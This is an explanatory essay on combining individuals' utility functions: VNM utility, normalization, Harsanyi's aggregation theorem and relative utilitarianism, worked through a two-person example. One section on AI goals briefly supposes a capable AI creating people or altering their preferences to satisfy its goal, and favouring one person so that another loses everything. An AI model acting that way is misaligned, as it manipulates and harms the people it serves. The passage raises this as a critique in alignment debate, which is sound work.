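# Fair weights for combining different people's preferences into one utility function

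## Utility functions, their arbitrary scales, and what a fair weighting must settle

Preference aggregation is the problem of combining several people's preferences into a single ranking of options, which a group, or someone acting for it, can use to decide. Economists and philosophers study it in social choice theory. A legislature choosing a tax plan faces this problem, and so does a couple choosing where to live. When people disagree, any rule that reaches a decision trades one person's wishes against another's, and so sets how much each person counts, even if no one intended it to.

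Knowing which option each person prefers is often not enough to choose for a group. Peitler and Schlag (2024), in *Putting Context into Preference Aggregation*, repeat Pearce's example of five kindergarten children and two options, x and y. Four of the children prefer x because it gives each of them 1,001 toys instead of 1,000. The fifth has a fatal illness, which y would cure and x would not. Option x wins a head count by four to one, but almost anyone who hears the details will choose y, because the fifth child's life is at stake and the others would each give up only one toy. A rule that reaches this verdict needs some measure of how much is at stake for each person, and the usual measure comes from gambles.

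### From gambles to numbers

John von Neumann and Oskar Morgenstern proved in the 1940s that anyone whose preferences between gambles meet four consistency conditions has a utility function: an assignment of numbers to outcomes such that the person always prefers the gamble with the higher expected number (each outcome's number times its probability, summed). The conditions go by the name of the von Neumann–Morgenstern (VNM) axioms. For any gambles L, M and N:

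- Completeness: the person prefers L to M, or M to L, or is indifferent between them.
- Transitivity: someone who prefers L to M and M to N also prefers L to N.
- Continuity: if M lies between L and N in the person's ranking, some mixture of L and N is exactly as good as M.
- Independence: someone who prefers L to M also prefers a gamble that yields L with some probability, and N otherwise, to the same gamble with M in the place of L.

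The proof also shows how to construct the utility function. Suppose that Ann and Ben must together choose one of five options, A to E. Ann likes A and D equally and more than the others, and she likes E least. We set her utility to 1 for A and 0 for E. To find her utility for C, we offer her a choice between C for certain and a gamble that yields A with probability p and E otherwise. She takes the gamble if p is close to 1 and C if p is close to 0, so by continuity she is indifferent at some value in between. If that value is 0.63, her utility for C is 0.63. By independence, we can replace each outcome in a complicated gamble with the A-or-E gamble that Ann finds equally good, until only a single overall chance of A remains. That chance equals the original gamble's expected utility, and Ann prefers whichever gamble makes it larger.

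Putting the same questions to Ben, with his own best option (B) and worst option (D) at the ends, completes the table.

| Option | Ann | Ben |
|---|---|---|
| A | 1 | 0.3 |
| B | 0.2 | 1 |
| C | 0.63 | 0.63 |
| D | 1 | 0 |
| E | 0 | 0.5 |

Ann's column summarises what she would choose, whatever her reasons, which may include concern for Ben. The recipe does not use any measure of pleasure or happiness.

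### Choosing a scale is choosing a weight

Assigning 0 to Ann's worst option and 1 to her best was a convention. The numbers could just as well be −40 and 60, provided that those in between are rescaled the same way. In general, if u is a utility function for Ann and a is positive, then a·u + b is another one. The expected value of a·u + b is a times the expected value of u, plus b, so the ranking of gambles stays the same. The textbook *Game Theory* (2013) states the standard result that preferences determine a VNM utility function up to a positive affine transformation, which means that only a and b are free to choose. Once two outcomes have their numbers, Ann's answers about gambles settle all the others. Squaring her original numbers would keep the order of the five options, but C would drop to about 0.40, which would describe a different person, one who would give up C for a 41 percent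 chance of A.

Temperature scales work the same way. Celsius and Fahrenheit differ in their zero and in the size of a degree, and no fact about heat makes either one the correct scale. But the ratio between two temperature differences is the same on both scales. Likewise, Ann's utility gain from E to C (0.63) is about 1.7 times her gain from C to A (0.37), and this ratio stays the same for every choice of a and b.

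These ratios are meaningful only within one person's utility function. *Statistical normalization methods in interpersonal and intertheoretic comparisons* gives the example that, from utility functions alone, it is meaningless to say that the difference between coffee and tea for Alice is twice the difference between beer and vodka for Bob. Suppose Alice and Bob share one pot, which can hold coffee or tea. Alice has utility 1 for coffee and 0 for tea, and Bob has 0 for coffee and 1 for tea, so the totals tie. But utilities of 0 and 2 describe Bob's preferences equally well, and with those tea wins. So do 0 and 0.5, and with those coffee wins. Adding up everyone's utility therefore requires first choosing a scale for each person.

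It becomes one when somebody fixes the scales, and fixing the scales is the same act as fixing the weights. Give each person a weight w, a positive number by which to multiply their utility before adding, so that the group's score for an option x is

w(Ann)·u(Ann, x) + w(Ben)·u(Ben, x).

If we replace Ben's utilities by ten times themselves plus five and divide his weight by ten, the scores of all the options change by the same constant, so their order stays the same. Adding a constant b to a person's utilities never affects the order, because it changes every option's score equally. Multiplying them by a positive factor a can change the order, and has the same effect as multiplying the person's weight by a. "Everybody has a weight of 1" therefore has no content until someone also states the scales, even though it sounds egalitarian. A planner who picks a scale for each person and then adds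 the utilities has already chosen the weights. Even Harsanyi's 1955 theorem, the best-known argument for adding utilities, yields a weighted sum without identifying the weights, as Peitler and Schlag point out.

A normalization is a rule that picks one scale for each person's utility function so that the numbers can be added. *Preference Elicitation for Policy Optimization and Application to Aligning Heart Transplantation* (2026) describes one way to merge the views of many stakeholders into a single utility function for a community. Each stakeholder's view is a list of non-negative numbers, one for each feature of an outcome. The method rescales every list until the squares of its entries sum to 1, and then takes the average. The paper also allows for making the entries themselves sum to 1, which can give a different result. Suppose one stakeholder cares only about the first of two features,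 with the list (1, 0), and another cares equally about both. The second stakeholder's list becomes (0.71, 0.71) under the rule with squares and (0.5, 0.5) under the rule with plain sums. After averaging, the second feature has 41 percent of the importance of the first under the rule with squares and 33 percent under the rule with plain sums. The stakeholders' preferences are the same in both cases, but a person with broad concerns has more influence under the rule with squares.

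*Interpersonally Comparable Utility* (Caradonna and Raines, 2026) starts from Luce and Raiffa's 1957 remark that two people's utilities seem to lack an "outside thing" against which to measure both. As a substitute, the paper proposes a change in the state of the world that everybody welcomes and that can be defined without mentioning anybody's preferences. The easiest case is an extra unit of some good that everyone values in the same simple way. Counting that change as one unit of utility for each person fixes everyone's scale relative to the others. But when preferences concern gambles, more than one change usually qualifies, so the choice of unit remains open.

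The choice of common unit can greatly change the weights, as the example of Ann and Ben shows. Both prefer C to E, and a full shift of probability from E to C gains Ann 0.63 and Ben 0.13. If this shift is the common unit, Ann's utilities are divided by 0.63 and Ben's by 0.13, so Ben's count nearly five times as much as Ann's. Both also prefer B to E, and a full shift from E to B gains Ann 0.2 and Ben 0.5. With that as the unit, Ann's utilities count two and a half times as much as Ben's. Caradonna and Raines show that several well-known ways of combining utilities, with quite separate justifications, differ only in the unit they implicitly use. A common unit is useful because it makes the weights explicit, but it does not make them fair. Where several units are available, Caradonna and Raines conclude that choosing between them requires further economic or normative reasons.

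### What a comparison between people would add

Perhaps the right scale is the one that matches the facts, so that if Ann gains more from a change than Ben loses, the numbers should reflect it. Judging how one person's gain compares in size with another's is an interpersonal comparison. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Social Choice Theory* uses the term more broadly. It includes comparisons of units, which set one person's gain or loss against another's; comparisons of levels, such as whether Ann under option B is worse off than Ben under option A; and comparisons with a zero line, such as a poverty threshold. Adding utilities requires only comparable units, so each person's numbers can be shifted up or down by a different amount, as long as everyone's are stretched by the same factor. A rule that gives priority to whoever is worst off requires comparable levels instead.

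Kenneth Arrow held that comparisons of utility between people are meaningless. His 1951 impossibility theorem shows that, without such comparisons, no rule for ranking three or more options can accept every possible set of individual rankings, always return a complete and transitive group ranking, respect unanimous preferences, avoid making one person a dictator, and rank any two options using only people's preferences between those two. Measuring utility from choices between gambles does not remove the impossibility, because Amartya Sen proved that it still holds when each person's utility scale can be changed independently of everyone else's. Making either units or levels of utility comparable between people is enough to avoid it. A normalization also avoids it, but gives up the last of Arrow's conditions, because it sets each person's scale using options beyond the two being compared.

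Whether a planner who normalizes utility functions is making an interpersonal comparison of welfare depends on how one reads the common scale. It can be read as a claim about how well off people are, or merely as a convention for sharing out influence. *Interpersonal Comparisons of What?* (*The Journal of Philosophy*, 2023) examines the old claim that social choice requires such comparisons, and finds it refuted on a narrow reading but supported by the current state of the field on a broader one.

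### What "fair" could mean

Some options can be ruled out before any weighing. Under the Pareto condition, if everyone prefers one option to another, the group must rank it higher. Ann and Ben both prefer C to E, so E can never come first. Peitler and Schlag adopt a slightly stronger version, under which the group ranks an option higher if it is at least as good for everybody and better for somebody. This also rules out D, because A is as good as D for Ann and better for Ben. D and E stay in the table because Ben's scale starts at D and Ann's at E. Ann and Ben disagree about every pair among A, B and C, so neither version can decide between those three. People appeal to fairness to decide, but they may mean quite different things by it.

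They may mean that names should not matter. This condition, called anonymity, requires that swapping people's names while keeping the same set of preferences does not change the group's ranking. If Ann had Ben's column and Ben had Ann's, the group should rank the five options exactly as before. A dictatorship fails this test, and so does a voting rule that gives some voters more votes than others, as the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy observes. But the test is weak, because it still allows a rule to favour people with particular tastes. For example, a rule that halves the utilities of whoever likes B best would pass, because it would halve Ann's if she were the one who liked B best.

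Someone who objects to that rule probably wants each person's preferences to have equal force. *Statistical normalization methods in interpersonal and intertheoretic comparisons* calls this "equal say", and much of the dispute over normalization is about how to measure it. Equal say concerns influence on the decision and doesn't guarantee how well anyone fares. If five friends vote every Friday on where to eat, the one with unusual tastes may lose every week despite having an equal vote.

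Anyone who finds that unfair is thinking of equal outcomes, which the numbers in the table don't measure. Option C has a value of 0.63 for both people, but this means only that C lies 63 percent of the way from each person's worst option to their best, in terms of the gambles they would accept. Whether Ann and Ben would be equally well off under C depends on how good their best options are and how bad their worst are. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy gives the example of one person who is content with cheap food and another who is satisfied only by caviar. If each gets their favourite meal, both are at the top of their scales, but it is far from obvious that we should treat them as equally well served. Weights are in any case poorly suited to making outcomes equal, because maximizing a weighted sum allows any loss to Ben if it comes with a large enough gain to Ann.

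Coherent extrapolated volition is Eliezer Yudkowsky's proposal that a very capable AI act on the preferences humanity would share if people knew more, thought longer and were more as they wish to be. Could Ann's and Ben's weights also come from what the two of them would want on reflection, instead of from a scale that someone else picked?

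## Harsanyi's theorem and the weights it leaves open

Weights, wherever they come from, matter only if a group should be adding utilities in the first place. Harsanyi (1955), in *Cardinal Welfare, Individualistic Ethics, and Interpersonal Comparisons of Utility*, argued that it should, with a theorem that rests on two assumptions:

- Each person's preferences between gambles satisfy the VNM axioms, and so do the group's.
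- If everyone is indifferent between two gambles, the group is indifferent between them too. This condition goes by the name of Pareto indifference.

It follows that the group's utility function is a weighted sum of the individual ones. More exactly, take any VNM utility functions u₁, …, uₙ for the n people and U for the group. Then there are numbers a₁, …, aₙ and b such that, for every gamble x,

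U(x) = a₁·u₁(x) + … + aₙ·uₙ(x) + b.

Only the weights, the a's, affect the ranking. The "group" can be a committee, a planner or anyone else who ranks options on behalf of others. The result is surprising because Pareto indifference seems to require so little. It applies only to pairs of gambles between which everyone is indifferent, yet it determines the form of the group's ranking where people disagree.

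### Why the group has to add

The following short proof is close to one that d'Aspremont and Mongin give in *A Welfarist Version of Harsanyi's Aggregation Theorem*. It starts by writing each gamble's expected utilities for Ann and Ben as a pair, such as (1, 0.3) for option A. If two gambles have the same pair, both people are indifferent between them. The group must then be indifferent too, so it gives both gambles the same utility. The group's utility therefore depends only on the pair.

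Suppose two gambles are mixed, so that x happens with probability p and y otherwise. Ann's expected utility for the mixture is the average of her utilities for x and y, weighted by p and 1 − p. The same is true for Ben, and for the group, because its preferences also satisfy the VNM axioms. So when we average two pairs of Ann's and Ben's utilities, the group's utility averages in the same proportion. The graph of the group's utility over these pairs is therefore a plane, with the formula a₁·u(Ann) + a₂·u(Ben) + b.

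The five options show how this works. Imagine two lotteries with fourteen equally likely tickets each. In one, ten tickets yield A and four yield E. In the other, five yield B and nine yield D. Ann's expected utility is 10/14 in both lotteries and Ben's is 5/14 in both, so the group has to be indifferent:

10·U(A) + 4·U(E) = 5·U(B) + 9·U(D).

Once the group chooses its utilities for B, D and E, this equation determines its utility for A, and a similar pair of lotteries determines its utility for C. The group can therefore choose three numbers freely, as many as the formula contains (two weights and the constant).

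Peitler and Schlag prove the general theorem in much this way, and note that Harsanyi's original proof contains a mistake. In *Harsanyi's Utilitarian Theorems without Tears*, Gustafsson and Kowalczyk (2025) point to an assumption that Harsanyi did not make explicit until 1992. The assumption is roughly that any outcome for one person can occur together with any outcome for another, and later proofs do without it.

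With that assumption, though, it is easier to see why the utilities are added. Gustafsson and Kowalczyk compare two coin tosses. In one, either both people get something good or neither does, and in the other, exactly one of them does. Each person has a one-half chance in both cases, so the two tosses must be equally good for the group. This is possible only if the joint benefit counts for as much as the sum of the two separate benefits.

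Their argument also gives the weights a concrete meaning. If the group's utility is 0 for an outcome that is worst for both people and 1 for an outcome that is best for both, then Ann's weight is the group's utility for an outcome that is best for her and worst for Ben, such as option D. Choosing Ann's weight therefore means deciding how good D is for the group. The theorem doesn't help with that decision, because it assumes the group already has a complete ranking. The weights record the comparisons between Ann and Ben that this ranking contains. *Harsanyi's Aggregation Theorem* (Mongin, 1994) discusses the philosopher John Broome's version of this point: a group that can rank every pair of gambles can also rank pairs where one gamble is better for one person and worse for another, so it must already have some way of comparing the first person's gain with the second's loss.

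### What the weights decide

Only the ratio of the weights affects the ranking, so we can give Ann weight w and Ben weight 1 − w. With both people's utilities scaled from 0 to 1, A scores 0.3 + 0.7w, B scores 1 − 0.8w, and C scores 0.63 whatever w is.

| Ann's share w | A | B | C | Winner |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.17 | 0.419 | 0.864 | 0.63 | B |
| 0.46 | 0.622 | 0.632 | 0.63 | B |
| 0.465 | 0.626 | 0.628 | 0.63 | C |
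| 0.48 | 0.636 | 0.616 | 0.63 | A |
| 0.71 | 0.797 | 0.432 | 0.63 | A |

B wins when w is below 0.4625, C wins between 0.4625 and about 0.471, and A wins above that. The shares in the top and bottom rows come from the two common units tried earlier. The group chooses B when the unit is the shift from E to C, and A when it is the shift from E to B. Both choices satisfy all of Harsanyi's assumptions.

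The compromise, C, wins only if Ann's utility counts between 86 and 89 percent as much as Ben's. The range is narrow because C is barely better than a gamble between A and B. A gamble that yields A with probability 0.535 and B otherwise has an expected utility of about 0.63 for each of them. If C were worth only 0.62 to each, both would prefer the gamble, and so would any group that respects unanimous preferences. The gamble's score is an average of the scores of A and B, so at least one of those would then beat C, whatever the weights.

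### When the weights are positive, and when they are unique

Pareto indifference does not guarantee that everyone's weight is positive. A group that ranks gambles by Ann's utility minus Ben's satisfies it, since the difference is the same for any two gambles between which both are indifferent. Mongin shows that no weight is negative if the group must rank x at least as high as y whenever x is at least as good for everyone. Ben's weight could still be zero, which would make Ann a dictator. Strong Pareto, the stronger condition that Peitler and Schlag adopt, makes all the weights positive and rules out D in favour of A. But a positive weight can be arbitrarily small, and if Ben's were one in a million, his preferences would do little more than break Ann's ties.

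The weights are unique, apart from a common factor, if nobody's utility function is a weighted sum of other people's plus a constant. d'Aspremont and Mongin describe a test for this condition, which requires that each person have a preference between some pair of gambles while everyone else is indifferent between them. Ann and Ben pass the test because only Ann has a preference between E and an even chance of B or D, which both give Ben an expected utility of 0.5, and only Ben has a preference between A and D.

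If a third person has exactly Ann's preferences, the group's ranking reveals only the sum of their two weights. The same ranking can even fit both a positive and a negative weight for the same person. Suppose the third person's utility function is instead the sum of Ann's and Ben's. A group that gives all three a weight of 1 then ranks everything exactly as if it gave Ann and Ben weights of 3 and the third person a weight of −1. *The Utilitarian Relevance of the Aggregation Theorem* (Fleurbaey and Mongin, 2015) contains a similar case. This problem arises easily in large populations. With five options, at most four people can have utility functions that are independent in the required sense. So even an observer who knew a large group's ranking perfectly might be unable to tell how much each member counts.

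Real groups will not respect unanimity perfectly, but the theorem still holds approximately if they come close. *On the stability of utilitarian aggregation* (Nascimento, 2025) considers groups that may rank an option below another even though it is at least as good for everyone, as long as the gap in the group's utility is at most ε. Some weighted sum with non-negative weights then lies within ε/2 of the group's utility for every option. Suppose two people are both indifferent between the second and third of three options but have opposite preferences about the first. A group with utilities 0, 0.9 and 1 for the three options violates Pareto indifference by 0.1. A weighted sum can yield 0, 0.95 and 0.95, which is never off by more than 0.05. An error of this size can still change a decision, since A beats C by only 0.02 when Ann and Ben have equal shares.

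### Does the sum measure well-being?

Harsanyi saw the theorem as support for utilitarianism, the view that the best outcome has the largest sum of well-being. Amartya Sen objected that it "does not yield utilitarianism as such", only linearity. The utilities in the theorem describe choices between gambles and may not be proportional to amounts of well-being.

Gustafsson and Kowalczyk illustrate the gap by supposing that utility is the square root of well-being, which makes people cautious about gambling with their well-being. If two people have 5 units of well-being each, their utilities add up to about 4.5. If one has 10 units and the other has none, the total is about 3.2. A group that adds utilities prefers the equal distribution, while a utilitarian is indifferent because both distributions contain 10 units of well-being. The group's ranking in this case fits prioritarianism, the view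 that a gain in well-being matters more the worse off its recipient is.

John Weymark pressed the objection further. The VNM axioms concern only which gambles people prefer, and many sets of numbers can represent the same preferences. For example, we could work out Ann's expected utility for each gamble and then square it. The squares put all gambles in the same order, but if we do this for everyone, the group's utility is no longer a weighted sum of the individual numbers. On this view, the sum comes from how we chose to represent preferences with numbers. In *Measurement Theory and the Foundations of Utilitarianism* (2005), Weymark concedes that a reply by Broome and Risse identifies a feature of expected utility theory that the objection had ignored, but he still finds the reply unsatisfactory on normative grounds.

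Fleurbaey and Mongin answer with an independent measure of well-being, as Sen had demanded. They imagine an old-fashioned utilitarian who knows everyone's well-being and ranks riskless outcomes by its sum. They assume that each person prefers outcomes that give them more well-being, but not that VNM utility is proportional to well-being. Their crucial assumption is that the utilitarian's ranking can be extended to gambles in a way that satisfies the VNM axioms and Pareto indifference. By Harsanyi's theorem, the utilitarian must then also be maximizing a weighted sum of VNM utilities. If the outcomes are varied enough, the sum of well-being and the weighted sum of utilities can rank them identically only if each person's VNM utility is their well-being, rescaled and shifted.

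In the square-root example, the utilitarian is indifferent between 5 units for each person, 10 for Ann alone and 10 for Ben alone. A weighted sum of square roots can tie the two unequal distributions only if the weights are equal, but then it ranks the equal distribution higher. So if people's utilities really are square roots of their well-being, the utilitarian's ranking has no extension of the required kind.

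The extension is therefore the obvious assumption to dispute. Fleurbaey and Mongin argue that Harsanyi could not consistently reject it and that Sen did not question it in his objection. But someone who thinks it is reasonable to be cautious about gambling with one's well-being has grounds to reject it. It also fails for anyone who rejects the VNM or Pareto conditions themselves, for instance because they think a fair lottery can be better than either of its outcomes. Even if Fleurbaey and Mongin's reply succeeds, it establishes only a weighted sum of well-being, as they acknowledge, so the weights may still be unequal.

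In *A reconsideration of the Harsanyi-Sen-Weymark debate on utilitarianism*, Greaves defends Harsanyi by questioning whether there was ever a separate scale of well-being that VNM utility could fail to match. Gustafsson and Kowalczyk repeat Greaves's analogy with boxes in a warehouse. We can tell which of two boxes is bigger by seeing which fits through the door, but "twice the size" could refer to length, surface or volume. Greaves argues that early utilitarians' talk of amounts of well-being was similarly indeterminate, and that Harsanyi was entitled to make it precise with VNM utility. But Greaves accepts the separate criticism that Harsanyi's theorem establishes only a weighted sum. The defence fixes the relative sizes of one person's gains and losses, but not how they compare with another person's.

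### Can the weights stay the same when preferences change?

Sen also objected that the weights in Harsanyi's theorem are not "determined independently of the utility functions to be aggregated". The theorem starts from one set of preferences and yields weights for that set. If Ben comes to like E more, we have to apply the theorem again, and the new weights need not resemble the old ones. A group could give Ann half the total weight today and a tenth after Ben changes his mind, and satisfy Harsanyi's assumptions both times.

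Mongin proves a version that meets this demand for a rule that produces a group ranking from every possible set of individual utility functions. Each ranking must satisfy the VNM axioms and Pareto indifference, and the ranking of any two gambles may depend only on people's utilities for those two. The same weights then apply to every set of utility functions. If the rule also satisfies anonymity, the weights are equal.

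This nearly derives fair weights, but the rule works with utility numbers, so somebody must still choose each person's scale. Requiring the same group ranking for every choice of scales would remove the need to choose, but by Sen's impossibility result, only a dictatorship then remains under the strong Pareto condition.

*Aggregation of Models, Choices, Beliefs, and Preferences* (2021) gives a weaker restriction on the weights. It assumes that if two groups with no members in common both prefer x to y, the combined group must prefer x as well. With at least four people, each person's weight can then depend on who they are and on their own preferences, but not on anyone else's. Ben's weight may change when he changes his mind about E, but not when Ann changes hers. This allows rules that set each person's scale from that person's utilities alone.

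### An AI in the place of the group

The theorem has also come up in the debate about what goals to give a very capable AI. One restatement puts the AI in the place of the group and uses three axioms. First, every person and the AI satisfy the VNM axioms. Second, whenever every person prefers one option to another, so does the AI. Third, everyone has the same strict preference between at least one pair of options. It follows that the AI maximizes a weighted sum of people's utilities.

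These axioms imply Harsanyi's condition, although they do not mention indifference. Suppose Ann and Ben are both indifferent between two gambles, x and y, and both prefer C to E. If we add a small chance of C to x and an equally small chance of E to y, both people prefer the new x to the new y, so the AI must too. This holds however small the chance is, so by continuity the AI cannot prefer the original y to the original x. Adding C to y and E to x instead shows that it cannot prefer x to y either, so it is indifferent.

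Some people have used the restatement to argue against adding a separate term for equality to an AI's goals. If the AI satisfies the VNM axioms but maximizes something other than a weighted sum, then for some pair of options, every person prefers one and the AI does not. Supporters of this argument say that the usual case for equality rests on people's aversion to risk, which their utility functions already reflect.

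Critics replied that anyone who dislikes the conclusion may reject one of several premises. Human choices often violate the VNM axioms. People also disagree about probabilities, so even when everyone agrees on a gamble, their agreement may rest on incompatible beliefs. A less obvious premise is that the population and its preferences are fixed, but a very capable AI could create people or change what they want, and so make its own goal easier to achieve.

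One critic proposed a further condition, that the AI should leave nobody worse off than they would have been without it. Suppose one person wants 90 percent of the universe turned into paperclips and another wants 90 percent turned into staples. Without the AI they would fight, and each would have a 30 percent chance of success. An AI that gives one of them even a slightly larger weight will certainly satisfy that person, and the other's chance will drop to zero.

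The three axioms do not prevent this, because they place few limits on the weights. An AI that served only one person would satisfy all three, since that person shares any preference that everyone has.

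## Giving everyone the same range from worst to best

Harsanyi's conditions allow weights so lopsided that one person decides almost everything. Relative utilitarianism prevents this by scaling everyone's utilities to the same range, with 0 for their worst option and 1 for their best. It then adds up the utilities and ranks the options by their totals. Ann's and Ben's columns already run from 0 to 1, so we only have to add them. A scores 1.30, C 1.26, B 1.20, D 1.00 and E 0.50, so the group chooses A.

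On any other scale, a person's weight is one divided by the difference in utility between their best and worst options. Range voting uses the same sum, but voters choose each candidate's score themselves, between 0 and 1.

In *Fair Utilitarianism*, Fleurbaey and Zuber (2017) trace the idea to Arrow's 1951 book, where Arrow credits Abraham Kaplan. They say people have criticized it almost as often as they have used it. Dhillon and Mertens (1999) named the rule in *Relative Utilitarianism*.

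### How an option nobody would choose can change the winner

One option dominates another if it is at least as good for everybody and better for somebody. Removing dominated options before adding up the utilities can change the result. Here A dominates D, and C dominates E. If we remove D and E, Ann's worst option is B and Ben's is A. Ann's remaining utilities run from 0.2 to 1, so we subtract 0.2 and divide by 0.8 to stretch them over the full range, which gives C a score of 0.5375. For Ben we subtract 0.3 and divide by 0.7, which gives C about 0.471. A and B now total 1 each and C totals about 1.009, so C wins.

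| Options on the list | A | B | C | Winner |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A, B, C, D, E | 1.30 | 1.20 | 1.26 | A |
| A, B, C, D | 1.30 | 1.00 | 1.17 | A |
| A, B, C, E | 1.00 | 1.20 | 1.10 | B |
| A, B, C | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.009 | C |

Ann's and Ben's preferences stay the same from row to row, and only the lengths of their scales change. With D on the list, Ben's loss from getting A instead of B is 0.7 of his range, because D would be even worse for him. Without D, the same loss is his whole range, so it counts for more. E has the same effect on Ann's scale. The menu is the set of available options, and a rule is menu-dependent if adding or removing an option can reverse its ranking of two others. Gonczarowski and Segev (2026) point out in *Quantifying Inefficiency* that Arrow called relative utilitarianism "extremely unsatisfactory" because dominated options affect its results.

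### Arrow's theorem and its unstated assumption

Arrow's impossibility theorem helps explain why this problem is hard to avoid. Relative utilitarianism gives up one of the theorem's conditions, the independence of irrelevant alternatives, which requires the group's ranking of x and y to depend only on how people rank x against y. Relative utilitarianism can violate this condition even when the menu stays fixed. Suppose Ben comes to like D as much as A and nothing else changes. A is now tied for the bottom of Ben's scale, so B beats A by 1.20 to 1.00, although neither Ann nor Ben has changed their mind about A and B.

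Peitler and Schlag argue that Arrow's independence condition combines two separate demands. The first is that the choice from a menu must not depend on anyone's preferences about options outside it. The second is menu independence, which means that the group uses a single ranking of all conceivable options for every menu. Arrow assumed this without stating it as a condition, and Peitler and Schlag know of only one earlier paper that noticed the assumption, by Sen in 1993.

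Both demands exclude information that can matter. In the kindergarten example, option x gives four children one more toy each and leaves the fifth to die. To show how little the toy matters, Peitler and Schlag add four outcomes that are conceivable but not available. In each, one of the other four children dies and everyone else gets 1,001 toys. If the extra toy is worth a thousandth of the distance between a child's worst and best outcomes, moving from x to y lowers the utility of each of the four children by 0.001 and raises the fifth's by nearly 1. Total utility is then about 5 under y and about 4 under x. But Arrow's condition rules out using the four extra outcomes because they are not available.

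Sen gives an example that casts doubt on menu independence. A polite guest may leave the last apple in the basket but take one if there are two. The guest's ranking of taking an apple against taking nothing then depends on whether there is another apple, and a group's view of what is fair may likewise depend on what else is available.

Peitler and Schlag weaken each demand in turn with the help of one definition. An option is comparable to a set of others if, for each person, some gamble over the set is exactly as good as the option. The gamble may be a different one for each person. C is comparable to the other four options, because for both Ann and Ben it lies between their best and worst. D is not, because Ben has nothing else as bad, and neither is E, because Ann has nothing else as bad. The weaker conditions are:

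- Removing comparable options from the menu does not change how the group ranks the rest. This replaces menu independence.
- The ranking of the menu does not depend on people's preferences about options outside it that are comparable to the other options, as long as they stay comparable. This replaces the ban on outside information.

Either weakening is enough to escape the impossibility. Peitler and Schlag also require that the group's preferences satisfy the VNM axioms, strong Pareto and anonymity. If they weaken menu independence alone, the only rule left is relative utilitarianism with each person's range taken over the menu. If they weaken the ban on outside information alone, the only rule left is relative utilitarianism with the range taken over all conceivable options. For n people, both theorems assume at least 2n + 4 conceivable options, so at least eight for Ann and Ben.

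Taking the range over all conceivable options handles the motivating cases better than taking it over the menu, because only the first rule gives the verdict that made Arrow's condition look unreasonable. When a menu has only two options, everyone with a preference gives 1 to one and 0 to the other, so the menu rule just counts how many people prefer each option. In the kindergarten, x would then win by four to one.

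### Where the equal weights come from

The proof of both theorems starts from Harsanyi's weighted sum and then uses symmetry to show that the weights are equal. Option D is best for Ann and worst for Ben. A hypothetical option F is its mirror image, worst for Ann and best for Ben. If D and F were the only options, the conditions would give the group no reason to prefer either, so it would have to be indifferent. Adding A, B, C and E does not change this, because all four are comparable to D and F. D's score in the weighted sum is Ann's weight and F's score is Ben's, so the weights must be equal. F is also comparable to the original five options, so removing it does not change how the group ranks them.

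Earlier derivations reach the same rule by other routes. Dhillon and Mertens also keep weakened versions of Arrow's conditions. They start from the point that nobody can tell how strongly a person prefers x to y from that pair alone, so other options must be considered. Their independence condition allows only redundant options to be ignored. An option is redundant if there is a single gamble over the other options that everyone finds exactly as good. This is a narrower class than the comparable options. C, for instance, is comparable but not redundant, since no gamble over the other four options gives both Ann and Ben 0.63.

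This weaker condition must be paired with a technical requirement that the rule respond continuously to changes in preferences. Börgers and Choo (2017), in *Revealed Relative Utilitarianism*, note that without this requirement, a person's weight could depend on how many others have the same preferences.

Börgers and Choo themselves imagine observing a planner's choices. From these they infer how much of Ann's chance of her best outcome the planner would give up to raise Ben's chance of his. They then assume three things about this rate of exchange:

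- The rate between two people does not depend on what anyone else wants. This excludes a planner who gives extra weight to people with unusual preferences in order to protect minorities.
- The rate does not change when someone changes their mind about a redundant option. Together with the first condition, this excludes a planner who gives less weight to people with "bad taste".
- Swapping people's preferences swaps their treatment.

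The theorem requires at least three people and more than six times as many options as people. Börgers and Choo present it as a description of how a planner might behave and say that the moral appeal of their conditions is irrelevant to that description. Anyone who uses the theorem to argue that relative utilitarianism is fair has to defend the conditions separately.

Segal (2000), in *Let's agree that all dictatorships are equally bad*, considers how to divide a stock of goods. The goods may go unused, so receiving nothing provides a natural zero. Each person's weight is one divided by the highest utility they could get from the whole stock. The key assumption, stated in the title, is that giving everything to Ann is exactly as bad as giving everything to Ben. This assumption makes the equality of D and F a premise.

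Edi Karni's 1998 derivation instead assumes that Ann and Ben are equally well off whenever each faces the same odds between their own best and worst outcomes. The group must then be indifferent about which of two people gets the better of two such prospects. Because each person can receive a separate prospect, the derivation suits dividing a budget better than a choice like Ann and Ben's, where both have to live with the same option.

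In *Impartiality and Relative Utilitarianism*, Karni and Weymark (2024) need only one set of preferences and one addition to Harsanyi's conditions. If two people have opposite and equally strong preferences between two gambles, and everyone else is indifferent, the group must be indifferent. Karni and Weymark measure strength of preference on the scale from 0 to 1. For example, replacing B with a gamble that yields A with probability 2/3 and D otherwise raises Ann's utility from 0.2 to 1 and lowers Ben's from 1 to 0.2. Ann's gain equals Ben's loss, so the group must be indifferent, and a weighted sum produces this tie only if Ann and Ben have equal weights.

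The proof is so short because the conclusion depends almost entirely on how strength of preference is measured. Someone who measured Ben's preferences on a scale twice as long as Ann's could accept the same principle of impartiality and conclude that Ben should have twice Ann's weight. Karni and Weymark call their measure a normative judgment, admit that the arguments for it are contentious, and do not claim that their theorem makes a compelling case for using relative utilitarianism. They also concede that adding a new option can reverse the group's ranking of old ones.

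### Taking the range only over undominated options

Gonczarowski and Segev keep the equal range but remove the influence of dominated options. They measure each person's range over the Pareto frontier, the set of options and gambles that nothing dominates. D and E are not on the frontier, so Ann's range runs from 0.2 to 1 and Ben's from 0.3 to 1 whether or not D and E are on the list. The weights are therefore 1/0.8 = 1.25 for Ann and 1/0.7, about 1.43, for Ben, and C wins in all four rows of the table above.

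Their rule assigns each option a number for its "social inefficiency", and six conditions determine it:

- An option that dominates another has a lower inefficiency.
- Reordering the people changes nothing.
- The inefficiency of a gamble is the average of the inefficiencies of its outcomes, weighted by their probabilities.
- Removing options does not change the differences in inefficiency between the remaining ones, provided that each person's best outcome and worst undominated outcome stay as good as before.
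- The differences also stay the same if the whole situation exists in several copies side by side, each with its own people.
- At least one option has an inefficiency of zero.

The conditions on dominance and gambles lead to a weighted sum, much as in Harsanyi's theorem. The fourth condition fixes two points on each person's scale, and together with the others it makes the distance between those points the same unit for everyone. An option's inefficiency is then the amount by which it falls short of the best available total, divided by the number of people. Only the unit of measurement remains free to choose. For Ann and Ben, C has an inefficiency of 0, A and B about 0.004 each, D 0.22 and E 0.49. Unlike a ranking, these numbers show how much the options differ, for instance that E is somewhat more than twice as inefficient as D.

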